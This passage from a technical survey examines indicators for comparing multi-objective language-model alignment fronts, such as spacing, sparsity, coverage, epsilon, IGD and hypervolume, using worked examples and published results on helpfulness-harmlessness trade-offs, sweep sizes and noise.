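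The sparsity values probably include a multiplier that the paper doesn't mention. Without one, a sparsity of 7,393 would mean that adjacent settings were typically about 120 reward units apart, which is implausible for a front with a hypervolume of 517. If the same multiplier applies to both methods, their order is unaffected, and Panacea's typical step on Llama 2 was about 2.4 times as long as Rewarded Soups'. Either a wider front or a few large gaps could explain the difference.

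Xie and colleagues noted in *Bone Soups* that a better front tends to have larger sparsity and spacing because it usually spans a wider range of scores. They therefore relied on hypervolume, the inner product and a measure of whether scores follow the weights, and used sparsity and spacing only when those results were very close.

Sparsity and spacing can mislead even as tie-breakers. A and B have equal hypervolumes when the reference point is at (−1.75, −1.75), and using either indicator to break the tie would select B. B has better sparsity almost entirely because it covers a smaller range of scores. It would be a poor choice for someone who needs a harmlessness score of 9.

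In a follow-up, *Merge and Guide*, the same team (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains more fully that treating lower values as better assumes a densely sampled front. Evaluating a language model at each setting takes a lot of compute, so their sweeps had only about ten settings. They consider the two indicators less convincing with so few points, and think the values reflect how much of the front a model covers more than how densely it covers it. If they are right, a higher value could be a good sign, though their results table still marks lower values as better.

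The follow-up's results for helpfulness and harmlessness fit this explanation. Rewards-in-Context again had the lowest sparsity (0.205) and the lowest hypervolume (1.989). The highest hypervolume (7.175) came from a new method that merges models and then steers each token using a second model's reward predictions. Its sparsity was 0.380.

MORLHF had the highest sparsity in that comparison, 0.420, with only six points on its front. Adding a point halfway along each of its five steps would cut every squared distance to a quarter and the sparsity to 0.105, about half the value for Rewards-in-Context, without widening the front or improving its existing points. Sparsity was also lower with more settings in Zhong and colleagues' experiments on chat styles. Rewarded Soups fell from 0.68 with three objectives and 21 settings to 0.03 with ten objectives and 715 settings, so those two values cannot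 be compared as measures of smoothness.

### Measuring extent as well

Researchers in evolutionary optimization treat evenness and extent as separate properties. Tanabe and Ishibuchi call them uniformity and spread. In *An Analysis of the Preferences of Distribution Indicators in Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization*, Falcón-Cardona, Nezhadmoghaddam and Bernal-Zubieta (2024) stress that a set can have one without the other. A table that includes spacing or sparsity therefore also needs a measure of extent.

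The simplest is the span of each objective, meaning its highest score minus its lowest. A's spans are 8 and 8, and B's are 3 and 3. Maximum Spread, as defined in *Interactive Hyperparameter Optimization in Multi-Objective Problems via Preference Learning* (2023), combines the spans into one number:

$$MS = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{m} (\max s_k - \min s_k)^2}.$$

This gives 11.3 for A and 4.2 for B. Like any distance, it changes with the units of each axis. Overall Pareto Spread avoids this by dividing the span on each axis by the range between the nadir point and the ideal point, which combines the best scores on each axis, and then multiplying the results. If both points come from the pooled front of A and B, A scores 1 and B scores 0.14, but adding a new baseline could change both values.

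A model can increase its extent by getting worse. If B's helpfulness-only point dropped from (7, 4) to (7, 0), its Maximum Spread would rise from 4.2 to 7.6, while its hypervolume, measured from (0, 0), would fall from 44 to 40. Spans help in interpreting the other indicators, but a wider span doesn't by itself mean a better model.

Some indicators combine extent and evenness. *MOCSA* uses two separate numbers: spacing, which should be small, and the average distance to the nearest neighbour, which should be large. A model that ignores its weights gets a misleadingly perfect spacing score, but its average distance is 0. The average distance is also small when the points form two tight clusters.

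*UMOEA/D* (2024), a paper on finding evenly spread solutions, uses the smallest distance between any two points, where higher is better. Falcón-Cardona and colleagues give the same formula but say that lower is better, presumably by mistake, since duplicate points would then score best. They left spacing out of their tests because earlier work had found it misleading in some situations. Among the nine indicators they did test, they considered those based on potential energy and on biodiversity promising.

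Riesz energy models the points as electric charges that repel each other. With two objectives and the usual settings, it sums $1/\text{distance}$ over all ordered pairs of points, so close pairs add a large penalty. Solow–Polasky diversity, which comes from biodiversity research, ranges from 1 to the number of points and can be read roughly as the number of distinct points in the set.

| Indicator | Better | A | B | Limit as all three points merge |
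|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance | Higher | 5 | 2.24 | 0 |
| Riesz energy | Lower | 0.89 | 2.26 | Infinite |
| Solow–Polasky diversity, scores divided by 10 | Higher | 2.98 | 2.61 | 1 |

All three rank A above B and give the worst possible value to a model that ignores its weights. Riesz energy also detects the two clusters, at 6.4 compared with 2.3 for four evenly spaced points between the same ends. None of them measures the quality of the points, and all of them depend on the number of points, so they suit comparisons between sweeps of the same length, alongside hypervolume or dominance as the measure of quality.

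### Where spacing and sparsity still help

Spacing and sparsity are most useful when the fronts being compared have similar endpoints and the same number of points. Two versions of one training recipe might meet these conditions. Two ways of choosing the weights for a single model might also meet them, and are worth comparing because evenly spaced weights don't necessarily give evenly spaced scores.

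Suppose developers retrain A so that its end points stay at (1, 9) and (9, 1), but its equal setting moves from (5, 6) to (2, 8.5). The model now behaves almost as cautiously at equal weights as at the harmlessness-only setting. Spacing rises from 0.66 to 4.31 and sparsity from 16.5 to 26.6. A change in extent can't explain these increases, because the end points haven't moved. Both indicators correctly reflect that the middle of the range has become less useful.

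In a case like this, the largest step is easier to interpret. It grows from 6.4 to 10.3, on a front whose ends are 11.3 apart, and the evaluator can identify the settings on either side of it. Developers could then run the model at weights between those settings to see whether the missing compromises exist.

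## Coverage, dominance counts and distance to a reference front

Indicators based on dominance compare one model's points with another's. Some count how many of the other model's points a model matches or dominates, and others measure how far a model falls short of the best points anyone has found. Spacing and sparsity don't make these comparisons, so they can't show which model scores better.

### Coverage of two sets

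Zitzler and Thiele's coverage of two sets, $C(X, Y)$, is the share of $Y$'s points that $X$ matches or dominates:

$$C(X, Y) = \frac{|\{y \in Y : \text{some } x \in X \text{ has } x_k \geq y_k \text{ for every } k\}|}{|Y|}.$$

No point in A matches or dominates any point in B, so $C(A, B) = 0$. B's point (6, 6) dominates A's point (5, 6), but no point in B matches or dominates either of A's end points, so $C(B, A) = 1/3$.

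The two coverage values don't necessarily add up to one, so a paper has to report both. Two identical sets score 1 in both directions, and two fronts that cross score 0 in both if no point on either dominates a point on the other. A reader who sees only that B covers a third of A can't tell whether A covers none of B or most of it.

If $C(X, Y) = 1$ and $C(Y, X)$ is below 1, then $X$ is better than $Y$ in the dominance sense, and hypervolume cannot rank $Y$ higher under any choice of units or reference point. Other results are harder to interpret, because coverage ignores how much better one point is than another. If B's middle point improved from (6, 6) to (8.9, 8.9), B would be a far better model, but it would still cover only a third of A. A tiny change can also reverse the result. If A's middle point is (5.999, 6), B covers a third of A and A covers none of B. Moving that point to (6.001,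 6) makes A cover a third of B and B cover none of A.

Coverage also depends on where the settings fall. Suppose an evaluator ran A at eight more settings and each scored just below (5, 6). B would then cover nine of A's eleven points, or 82%, although A's front would be unchanged.

With three or more models, coverage can even produce a cycle. Each of the models below has three settings.

| Weights | Model D | Model E | Model F |
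|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | (2, 10) | (1, 9) | (0, 8) |
| Equal | (4, 4) | (6, 6) | (5, 5) |
| Helpfulness only | (9, 1) | (8, 0) | (10, 2) |

D covers two-thirds of E's points, and E covers one-third of D's. E beats F and F beats D by the same margin, so no ranking of the three agrees with all these results. Hypervolume can't produce a cycle like this because it gives each model a single number. With the reference point at (0, 0), the hypervolumes are 39 for E, 35 for F and 33 for D.

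Adding an objective can lower coverage but never raise it, because a point must then be at least as good on one more score to cover another. If A's middle point scored 6 on conciseness and B's middle point scored 5, B's coverage of A would fall from one-third to zero. With ten objectives, each model may well cover almost none of the other's points, even if one model is much better on nearly every objective.

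### Other meanings of "coverage"

Papers on language models often use "coverage" for something else. Karouzos and Aletras use it for hypervolume. Yang and colleagues infer better coverage from a higher hypervolume and a shorter distance to a reference front. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) link coverage to Maximum Spread in *Beyond Compromise*, a paper that treats training for several objectives as a negotiation. They compute Maximum Spread as the square root of the mean squared span across objectives.

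Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Problems*, use "coverage" to mean the portion of the front that a method reaches. In an experiment on training a reward model for five qualities, the area their method enclosed on a plot was 36% to 67% larger than the areas enclosed by the other methods.

These meanings can favour different models, as A and B show.

| What "coverage" refers to | A | B | Better |
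|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the other model's points matched or dominated | 0 | 1/3 | B |
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 37 | 44 | B |
| Maximum Spread, as Tan and colleagues define it | 8 | 3 | A |

A claim of "better coverage" therefore needs the name of the indicator beside it.

### Non-dominated points within one sweep

A simpler indicator counts how many of a model's settings are on its own front. Karouzos and Aletras report it for their adapter method, LambdaMix. On the helpfulness and harmlessness task, ten of LambdaMix's eleven settings were non-dominated with both Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. The prompt-reading baseline had four non-dominated settings with the 27B model and five with the 9B model. The count helps a developer decide which settings to offer, because the dominated ones are redundant.

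Like spacing and sparsity, the count doesn't measure how good the trade-offs are. It can fall when a model improves. If A gained a setting that scored (9, 9), that point would dominate the other three. The count would drop from three to one, although hypervolume would rise from 37 to 81.

Karouzos and Aletras's published results include several such mismatches. In the table, linear interpolation, TIES, DARE and task arithmetic merge specialist models, and HoE routes among specialist adapters.

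| Task and base model | Method | Non-dominated settings | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, Qwen3.6-27B | LambdaMix | 10 of 11 | 0.855 |
| | TIES | 10 of 11 | 0.747 |
| | DARE | 10 of 11 | 0.748 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, Olmo 3 7B | Linear interpolation | 11 of 11 | 0.624 |
| | HoE | 10 of 11 | 0.784 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, Qwen3-4B | DARE | 7 of 11 | 0.738 |
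| | Task arithmetic | 1 of 25 | 0.765 |
| Mathematics with formatting instructions, Qwen3.5-9B | LambdaMix | 8 of 11 | 0.810 |
| | DARE combined with TIES | 11 of 11 | 0.678 |

On Qwen3.6-27B, TIES and DARE have the same count as LambdaMix, although LambdaMix dominates all their settings. Task arithmetic has the lowest count in the table because one of its 25 settings dominates the other 24. On Qwen3-4B, however, task arithmetic has the highest hypervolume of any baseline.

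Duplicates can also inflate the count of non-dominated points, because identical points don't dominate each other. A model that returned the same scores at all eleven settings would get the maximum count of eleven, as well as a perfect spacing score. Karouzos and Aletras avoid this by counting distinct pairs of scores, which would give that model a count of one. On the rewriting task with Qwen3.6-27B, five of LambdaMix's settings gave the same pair, so the sweep contained only seven distinct pairs, six of them non-dominated. If the repeated pair is one of the six, counting every setting separately would have given ten.

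As with spacing, merging exact duplicates doesn't help when scores differ slightly by chance, since random differences alone can leave several points non-dominated.

### Counting one model's points against another's

Comparing points across models provides evidence of quality. On the helpfulness and harmlessness task, LambdaMix dominates every baseline setting with both of the larger Qwen models, so its coverage of each of the 16 baselines is 1. The baselines have 148 settings in total, some of which are equivalent.

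The baselines' coverage of LambdaMix can't be more than one-eleventh. Each baseline point is dominated by some LambdaMix setting. If the baseline point matched or dominated a point on LambdaMix's front, that setting would dominate the same point, which is impossible because no LambdaMix setting dominates a point on the front. The baselines could therefore match or dominate only the one LambdaMix setting, out of eleven, that is not on its front. This is much stronger evidence than a hypervolume lead from a single reference point, because LambdaMix would lead from any reference point that all the scores exceed.

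Full coverage doesn't show that a model offers a wide range of good settings. On Qwen3.5-9B, the highest baseline scores were 5.439 for helpfulness and 8.488 for harmlessness. At weights (0.4, 0.6), LambdaMix scored 5.501 and 8.622, so this one setting dominates all 148 baseline settings. LambdaMix would still have full coverage if its other ten settings were useless.

The equal-weights setting clearly leads on helpfulness, at 5.586, but its harmlessness score of 8.487 is 0.001 below the best baseline's. That difference is too small for any user to notice, but it means the equal-weights setting does not dominate one of the baseline settings.

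### The epsilon indicator

The additive epsilon indicator solves this problem by measuring how much a model would have to improve to cover another. It is the smallest amount that, added to every score of $X$, would make $X$ cover $Y$:

$$I_{\epsilon+}(X, Y) = \max_{y \in Y}\, \min_{x \in X}\, \max_k\, (y_k - x_k).$$

The innermost step finds the largest shortfall, on any objective, of a point in $X$ against a point in $Y$. The middle step picks the point in $X$ with the smallest such shortfall, and the outer step takes the largest of these smallest shortfalls over all points in $Y$.

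The hardest point of B for A to cover is (7, 4). A's closest point, (5, 6), is 2 short on helpfulness, so $I_{\epsilon+}(A, B) = 2$. The hardest points of A for B to cover are its two end points. B's (4, 7) is 2 short of (1, 9) on harmlessness, and B's (7, 4) is 2 short of (9, 1) on helpfulness, so $I_{\epsilon+}(B, A) = 2$ as well. Each model would need to add 2 to every score to cover the other, so they tie on this indicator.

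A value of zero or less means that $X$ covers $Y$. If each model's scores change by at most 0.002, the indicator changes by at most 0.004, so it doesn't reverse suddenly as coverage can. But it measures only the worst shortfall, so a model that is 2 short at one point gets the same value as a model that is 2 short everywhere. Reymond and colleagues preferred this indicator, with the true front as $Y$, to hypervolume.

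A multiplicative version finds the smallest factor by which to multiply every score. Zhang and colleagues appear to use it, because each method scores 1 against itself in their results, and the additive version would give 0. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for five qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, by choosing how much weight to give each training dataset. They used their method to train five models, each with 96% of the preference weight on one quality, and compared these with two earlier methods, MOML and MoCo.

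| Method | Factor needed to cover the new method's five models | New method's hypervolume relative to this method's |
|---|---|---|
| MOML | 1.167 | 5.7 |
| MoCo | 1.239 | about 5,700 |

Raising MoCo's scores by 24% would be enough to cover all five of the new models, even though its hypervolume is 5,700 times smaller than theirs. With a reference point at zero, multiplying five scores by 1.239 would multiply the hypervolume by only $1.239^5 = 2.9$. If both indicators use the same scores, the reference point therefore can't be at zero. It must be close to MoCo's scores, which makes MoCo's hypervolume tiny.

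The same results suggest that the five new models are fairly similar to one another. Any one of them would need only 3.5% to 5.6% higher scores to cover the whole set.

### Inverted generational distance

Inverted generational distance (IGD) averages the shortfalls instead of reporting the worst one. It starts from a reference front $R$, a stand-in for the true front, and finds the distance from each of its points to the model's nearest point:

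$$\text{IGD}(X, R) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{z \in R}\, \min_{x \in X} \lVert z - x \rVert.$$

A lower IGD is better. Generational distance is measured in the opposite direction, from each of the model's points to the nearest reference point, so unlike IGD it doesn't penalize a model for failing to reach part of the front.

If the reference front combines the non-dominated points of A and B, it contains all three of B's points and A's two end points. A's point (5, 6) is excluded because B dominates it. B has a generational distance of 0, since all its points are on the reference front, and A's is 0.33, but A has the lower IGD.

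| Reference point | Distance to A | Distance to B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | 0 | 3.61 |
| (4, 7) | 1.41 | 0 |
| (6, 6) | 1 | 0 |
| (7, 4) | 2.83 | 0 |
| (9, 1) | 0 | 3.61 |
| IGD (average) | 1.05 | 1.44 |

A wins because B is far from the two ends of the front.

IGD is not Pareto-compliant, because ordinary distance also increases when a model is better than a reference point on some objective. Suppose two models without adjustable weights score (7, 6) and (3, 6) on helpfulness and harmlessness, and a third model has settings at (1, 9), (2, 8) and (3, 7). The first model dominates the second because it is more helpful and equally harmless. The reference front consists of (7, 6) and the third model's three points. The first model's IGD is 4.05 and the second's is 2.71. Lower is better, so the dominated model ranks higher. Its lower helpfulness puts it closer to the third model's very cautious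 settings.

A variant called IGD+ counts only the objectives on which the model falls short. It replaces the distance with

$$d^+(z, x) = \sqrt{\sum_k \max(z_k - x_k,\, 0)^2}.$$

The first model now scores 1.5 and the second 2.5, which is the right order. Improving a score never increases $d^+$, so on a given reference front a set never scores worse than a set it dominates. The two sets can still tie if the points that differ are not the nearest to any reference point, so IGD+ is only weakly Pareto-compliant. A and B also tie on IGD+, at 0.80 each.

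### Pooled reference fronts

Because nobody knows the true front for language models, researchers build the reference front from their own results. Tan and colleagues pooled the points of every algorithm they tested and kept the non-dominated ones. Yang and colleagues did the same with seven methods.

This procedure favours whichever method supplies most of the pool, because a method's distance to its own points is zero. A method that supplies the whole pool has an IGD of zero, however far it is from the true front. On the two larger Qwen models, LambdaMix dominates every baseline setting, so a front pooled from LambdaMix and the baselines would consist of LambdaMix's own ten non-dominated points, and its IGD would be zero. Tan and colleagues wrote that their method's front envelops all the baselines. Where that is literally true, their method's IGD must also be zero, and the value adds nothing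 to what the plot already shows.

A method can also score better just because it was run at more settings. Suppose the evaluator runs B at two more weights and gets (5, 6.5) and (6.5, 5). Both points enter the pool and add two zeros to B's average, though they bring B no closer to A's end points. B's IGD falls from 1.44 to 1.03 and A's rises from 1.05 to 1.08, so B now scores better.

Adding another method can have the same effect. Suppose B has only its original three settings and a third model scores (3, 9) and (9, 3). These points dominate A's end points and replace them in the pool.

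| Results in the pool | A: IGD | B: IGD | A: IGD+ | B: IGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.05 | 1.44 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A and B, with two more settings for B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| A, B and a third model at (3, 9) and (9, 3) | 1.85 | 0.89 | 1.60 | 0.80 |

A and B don't change between the first and last rows, but A goes from leading on IGD to trailing by a large margin. IGD+ goes from a tie to a win for B, so a weakly Pareto-compliant indicator can still change its ranking when the pool changes.

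A strong method can change the reference front, but a failed baseline has no effect on it because dominated points are excluded. A very bad baseline can, however, move the pooled reference points used for hypervolume. Papers that rescale scores to the observed range before calculating IGD, as Yang and colleagues did, may be vulnerable to both strong methods and bad baselines, because a bad baseline can stretch one axis more than another and so change which distances count most.

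Yang and colleagues used pooled fronts to compare their method, APO, with six alternatives. APO groups users with compatible preferences and trains a shared starting model for each group, which then adapts to each new user from 20 examples. The comparison covered two datasets and two base models, giving 24 combinations of user group, dataset and base model. APO had the lowest or joint-lowest IGD in 21 of them. The table gives the averages for two of the four experiments. FedAvg combines updates from many users, FSPO learns first from synthetic users, and DITTO learns from demonstrations.

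| Method | Fed-ChatbotPA, Llama: hypervolume | Fed-ChatbotPA, Llama: IGD | UltraFeedback, Qwen: hypervolume | UltraFeedback, Qwen: IGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APO | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| FSPO | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| FedAvg | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Base model | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| DITTO | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

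APO is first or tied for first on both indicators in both experiments, so its lead doesn't depend on IGD alone. In several of the UltraFeedback groups with Qwen, its IGD was 0.00 or 0.01, most likely because APO supplied nearly all of the pooled front, so most of the distances were from APO's points to themselves. These values don't show that APO is close to the best achievable trade-offs. They would probably rise if a stronger method were added to the comparison, even though APO itself would be no worse.

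Yang and colleagues also built a separate pooled front for each preference vector. All the points on such a front share the same preference vector, so a low IGD in this study doesn't show that a model moves along the front when the vector changes.

Researchers can reduce the bias by running every method at the same number of settings and reporting how many points in the pool came from each. Two of the five points came from A and three from B. Researchers can also leave each method out of the pool in turn, as they can when checking hypervolume's reference point.

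A stricter test builds the reference front only from a model's competitors, so that no model is scored against its own points. Ordinary IGD works badly for this test. B's nearest point to A's (5, 6) is (6, 6), which adds a distance of 1 to B's total even though B's point is better. With IGD+, that distance is zero. Measured against each other's fronts, A and B both score 1.33 on IGD+, so they are still tied.

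## The number of sampled weights and the noise in each point

Running a model at more weights can bring it closer to a pooled reference front, and it never lowers the model's hypervolume. Each extra setting adds a box to the dominated region, so the region either grows or stays the same.

### How much a longer sweep adds

Suppose the evaluator runs A at two more weights, one on each side of the equal setting, and gets (3, 8) and (8, 3). The slices from (0, 0) now have areas of 9, 16, 12, 9 and 1. A's hypervolume rises from 37 to 47, past B's 44, though neither model has changed.

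Giving B two more settings as well makes the comparison fairer, but B gains much less than A. If the new settings score (5, 6.5) and (6.5, 5), B's hypervolume rises to 45. B leads by 7 when each model has three settings, but A leads by 2 when each has five.

A gains more because its points are further apart. If each score only rises or only falls as the weights change, a new point must lie in the rectangle between its two neighbours. Extra settings, however many, can therefore add at most the total area of these rectangles.

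| Settings per model | A: measured | A: highest possible | B: measured | B: highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 | 69 | 44 | 48 |
| 5 | 47 | 64 | 45 | 47 |

With three settings each, the ranges overlap, so a finer sweep could put either model ahead. With five, A has already reached the most that B could achieve, so a finer sweep can't put B ahead. The calculation needs only the published points, but it fails if a score reverses direction between two settings.

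A straight front shows the size of the effect more generally. For $n$ evenly spaced settings on the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), the hypervolume from (0, 0) is

$$HV = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2(n-1)}.$$

This gives 0.25 for three settings, 0.375 for five and 0.45 for eleven. The same front therefore scores 20% higher with eleven settings than with five, and 80% higher than with three. Placing the reference point 10% beyond the ends of the front reduces the 20% gap between five and eleven settings to 13%.

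### Baselines trained once per weight

It is tempting to sample more weightings for a steerable model than for a baseline that trains one model per weighting, because each extra weighting requires no training for the steerable model but a full training run for the baseline.

In their tests on long answers, Xie and colleagues compare fronts with very different numbers of points. Their method (Bone Soup) and Rewarded Soups had nine to eleven points on each front, while MORLHF, the baseline with one model per weighting, had two or three. They don't state how many weights MORLHF used, but this can be inferred from its controllability, which is the share of pairs of settings in which both scores move in the same direction as their weights. If controllability is perfect, every setting is on the front. MORLHF had perfect controllability and two front points for factuality against relevance, so it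 must have had just two settings. By the same reasoning, it had three for completeness against relevance. Its controllability of 0.33 for factuality against completeness requires at least three.

| Objectives | MORLHF: points on front | MORLHF: hypervolume | Bone Soup: points on front | Bone Soup: hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality, relevance | 2 | 0.27 | 11 | 0.35 |
| Completeness, relevance | 3 | 0.61 | 10 | 0.86 |
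| Factuality, completeness | 2 | 0.16 | 9 | 0.20 |

Bone Soup's hypervolume is 25% to 41% higher, but sampling a straight front at eleven settings instead of three raises its hypervolume by 80%. The hypervolumes are therefore weak evidence that Bone Soup is better. Xie and colleagues wrote that Bone Soup closely approximates MORLHF on factuality against relevance, where its hypervolume is 30% higher.

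Karouzos and Aletras handled the problem more carefully. They trained five specialists with each of two algorithms, at helpfulness weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and ran their own model, LambdaMix, at eleven weights. Their main hypervolume claim compares LambdaMix only with the conditioned and merged baselines. They reported separately that LambdaMix with equal weights beats all ten specialists on both helpfulness and harmlessness. This comparison is fair despite the unequal sweeps, because it uses only one LambdaMix setting. One merging baseline in the paper has 25 settings, so an unequal sweep can also favour a baseline.

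A full sweep of separately trained models takes a lot of compute but is possible. Zhong and colleagues trained eleven models for one experiment. Lee and colleagues also trained eleven, which took 101.94 GPU hours, compared with 8.95 for their steerable model. They plotted the eleven models but left them out of their table of hypervolumes, which averages over five seeds. Training five sets, one per seed, would have taken about 510 GPU hours.

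### Grids for three or more objectives

Even a model that needs no retraining becomes expensive to sweep when there are many objectives. If the weights move in steps of $1/H$ and there are $m$ objectives, the number of settings is

$$\binom{H+m-1}{m-1}.$$

The formula counts the ways to divide $H$ equal units of weight among $m$ objectives. With two objectives and steps of 0.1, it gives the usual eleven settings. Xie and colleagues used the same steps for three objectives, which gives 66 settings.

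| Objectives | Step | Settings | Settings that give every objective some weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 21 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 56 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 126 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 715 | 0 |

These are the grids Zhong and colleagues used for their chat styles. The last column comes from dividing the units so that every objective gets at least one. Ten objectives with steps of 0.25 have only four units to share. Each setting can therefore give weight to at most four styles, so none of the 715 settings represents a user who wants a little of all ten. Steps of 0.1 would cover that user but require 92,378 settings.

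### Why even weights give uneven points

As Lee and colleagues note, Das and Dennis showed in 1997 that evenly spread weights in a weighted sum can produce very unevenly spread points, because a weight selects a slope on the front rather than a position. A policy that maximizes $w$ times helpfulness plus $1-w$ times harmlessness settles where the front's slope is $-w/(1-w)$, since a small move along the front there gains as much on one term as it loses on the other. A tiny change in weight therefore moves the policy a long way where the front is nearly straight, while a wide range of weights leads to the same policy at a sharp corner.

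Suppose A's three points were the only ones that training could reach, and developers trained a separate policy for each of the usual eleven weights. Moving from (1, 9) to (5, 6) gains 4 on helpfulness and loses 3 on harmlessness, which is worthwhile when $w$ exceeds 3/7. Moving from (5, 6) to (9, 1) gains 4 and loses 5, which is worthwhile when $w$ exceeds 5/9. Five runs would end at each extreme, and only the run with equal weights would end at (5, 6).

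### Choosing weights to spread the points

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, correct for this by choosing weights that divide the front into stretches of equal length. If $f(w)$ is the point that training reaches at weight $w$ and $L$ is the length of the whole front, then

$$\Phi(w) = \frac{1}{L}\int_0^w \lVert f'(u) \rVert \, du$$

is the share of the front covered by the time the weight reaches $w$. To divide the front into $N$ equal stretches, a developer trains at the weights where $\Phi$ equals $0, 1/N, 2/N, \dots, 1$.

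In some simple problems $\Phi$ has an exact formula. For language models it is unknown, so SURF estimates it during training:

1. Start with evenly spaced weights.
2. Train each policy for a limited number of steps, continuing from its previous version.
3. Measure the distances between neighbouring points and add them up to estimate $\Phi$.
4. Blend the new estimate with the old one, choose new weights from the result, and return to the second step.

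For A, the two distances are 5 and 6.40, so the equal-weight setting lies 44% of the way along the path. With straight-line interpolation, the halfway point is at a helpfulness weight of 0.555. An update that moves 30% of the way to the new estimate, as in the paper's language model experiment, would change the middle weight from 0.5 to about 0.52.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, under conditions such as a smooth front, the error in $\Phi$ shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor proportional to $1/N^2$. The error stops shrinking there because a few straight segments can only approximate a curve.

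They experimented on three simulated control tasks and on summarizing Reddit posts. They measured evenness by the coefficient of variation of the gaps between neighbouring points, which is the gaps' standard deviation divided by their mean. Unlike spacing and sparsity, this measure doesn't penalize a wide front, because doubling every gap leaves it unchanged.

| Task | Hypervolume: even weights | Hypervolume: SURF | Variation in gaps: even weights | Variation in gaps: SURF |
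|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 0.00183 | 0.00387 | 1.09 | 0.08 |
| Fishwood | 0.240 | 0.239 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Mountain car | 890 | 1,110 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Reddit summarization | 3.76 | 4.03 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

SURF spaced the points more evenly on every task, but its effect on hypervolume varied widely. Hypervolume doubled on Deep Sea Treasure, where evenly spaced weights had left long stretches of the front empty, but didn't improve on Fishwood.

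The summarization experiment used a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with six settings and the same training budget for both methods. Jiang and colleagues scored the models on ten batches of 64 prompts, and the standard deviation of the hypervolume across batches was 0.35 for SURF and 0.31 for even weights. If the batches are treated as independent, the hypervolume lead of 0.27 is a little under two standard errors, while the improvement in evenness is more than five. The spread between batches doesn't measure how much the result would change if the models were trained again.

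SURF handles two objectives, where the front is a curve. *SURFACE* (Jiang, Sattigeri and Chen, 2026) extends the idea to three or more, where the front is a surface, so it measures areas instead of lengths. It keeps fixed settings at the corners of the weight grid, trains the others in parallel, and fits a surface through the resulting points. It then estimates how much of the surface each part of the grid covers and moves weights towards the parts that cover the most. Developers can also ask for more points in some regions, such as those with the trade-offs most users want.

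The error floor for SURFACE is proportional to $N^{-2/(m-1)}$ for $m$ objectives. Halving it takes twice as many settings with three objectives, four times as many with five, and about 23 times as many with ten. The method did well against nine baselines on benchmarks that included standard test functions and simulated control tasks. Even with careful placement, though, mapping a ten-objective front accurately takes many settings.

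An evaluator could use the same approach on a finished steerable model by running extra weights where the gaps are largest. However, lengths and areas depend on the units of each axis, so rescaling helpfulness would change which weights are chosen. Users also set the weight rather than a position on the curve. If a model's behaviour barely changes between 0 and 0.4 and then jumps, a sweep at evenly spaced weights shows what users will experience, but adding weights in the gaps hides it. Evenly spaced weights are therefore better for testing the controls, although adding weights in the gaps gives a better map of the available trade-offs.

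### Noise in the mean scores

Each point on a plot is an estimate. A different sample of test prompts would give different means, and so would sampling new responses to the same prompts. With $n$ prompts and $k$ responses to each, the variance of a mean score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_p^2 + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{k}\right),$$

where $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance between prompts and $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance between responses to the same prompt. Extra responses reduce only the second term, while extra prompts reduce both.

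Noise does more than blur the hypervolume. It tends to raise it for a model whose settings are close together. A set's hypervolume is at least as large as that of any one of its points, however the noise falls, so the same is true of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[HV(S)] \geq \max_{p \in S}\, \mathbb{E}[HV(\{p\})].$$

A model that ignores its weights has the same true scores at every setting, say (6, 6). If the errors on the two objectives are independent, a single noisy point has an expected hypervolume of 36, the correct value. With eleven settings, the highest helpfulness score and the highest harmlessness score both enlarge the union, even if they come from different settings. The highest of eleven independent normal errors averages 1.59 standard deviations above zero. The table assumes that individual responses have a standard deviation of 2 and that errors at different settings are independent.

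| Test prompts | Standard error of each mean | Expected hypervolume of eleven settings | Excess over 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.25 | 40.8 | 13% |
| 256 | 0.125 | 38.4 | 7% |
| 1,024 | 0.0625 | 37.2 | 3% |

A responsive model gets almost no such bonus. If its points are far enough apart that noise never changes their order, independent errors average out, because two-objective hypervolume multiplies each width by a height. With a standard error of 0.25, A would still score about 37 on average. Noise therefore narrows the hypervolume gap between models that follow their weights and models that don't.

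Using the same prompts at every setting reduces the problem, because an unusually easy set of prompts then shifts all the points together and cannot create a false spread between them. If a model ignores its weights and always picks its most likely next token, all eleven points will be identical and the excess disappears. The excess may not disappear for models that receive the weights in the prompt, because changing "70%" to "80%" can alter the wording of a response without making it more helpful.

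### Fronts that arise by chance

Noise can also make a single trade-off look like several. Take eleven settings with the same true scores and independent noise on two objectives, and sort them from the highest helpfulness score to the lowest. The first is always non-dominated. The second is non-dominated only if it has the higher harmlessness score of the first two, which has a probability of 1/2. In general, the $k$th is non-dominated only if its harmlessness score is the highest so far, with probability $1/k$. The expected number of non-dominated settings is therefore

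$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{11} = 3.02.$$

With three objectives, the expected number is 5.3. A count of three on a two-objective plot is therefore no evidence that the weights have any effect. On such a plot, counts of four or more arise by chance 32% of the time, and five or more 11%. The prompt-reading baseline's counts of four and five in Karouzos and Aletras's tests could therefore have arisen by chance, while LambdaMix's count of ten would almost never do so.

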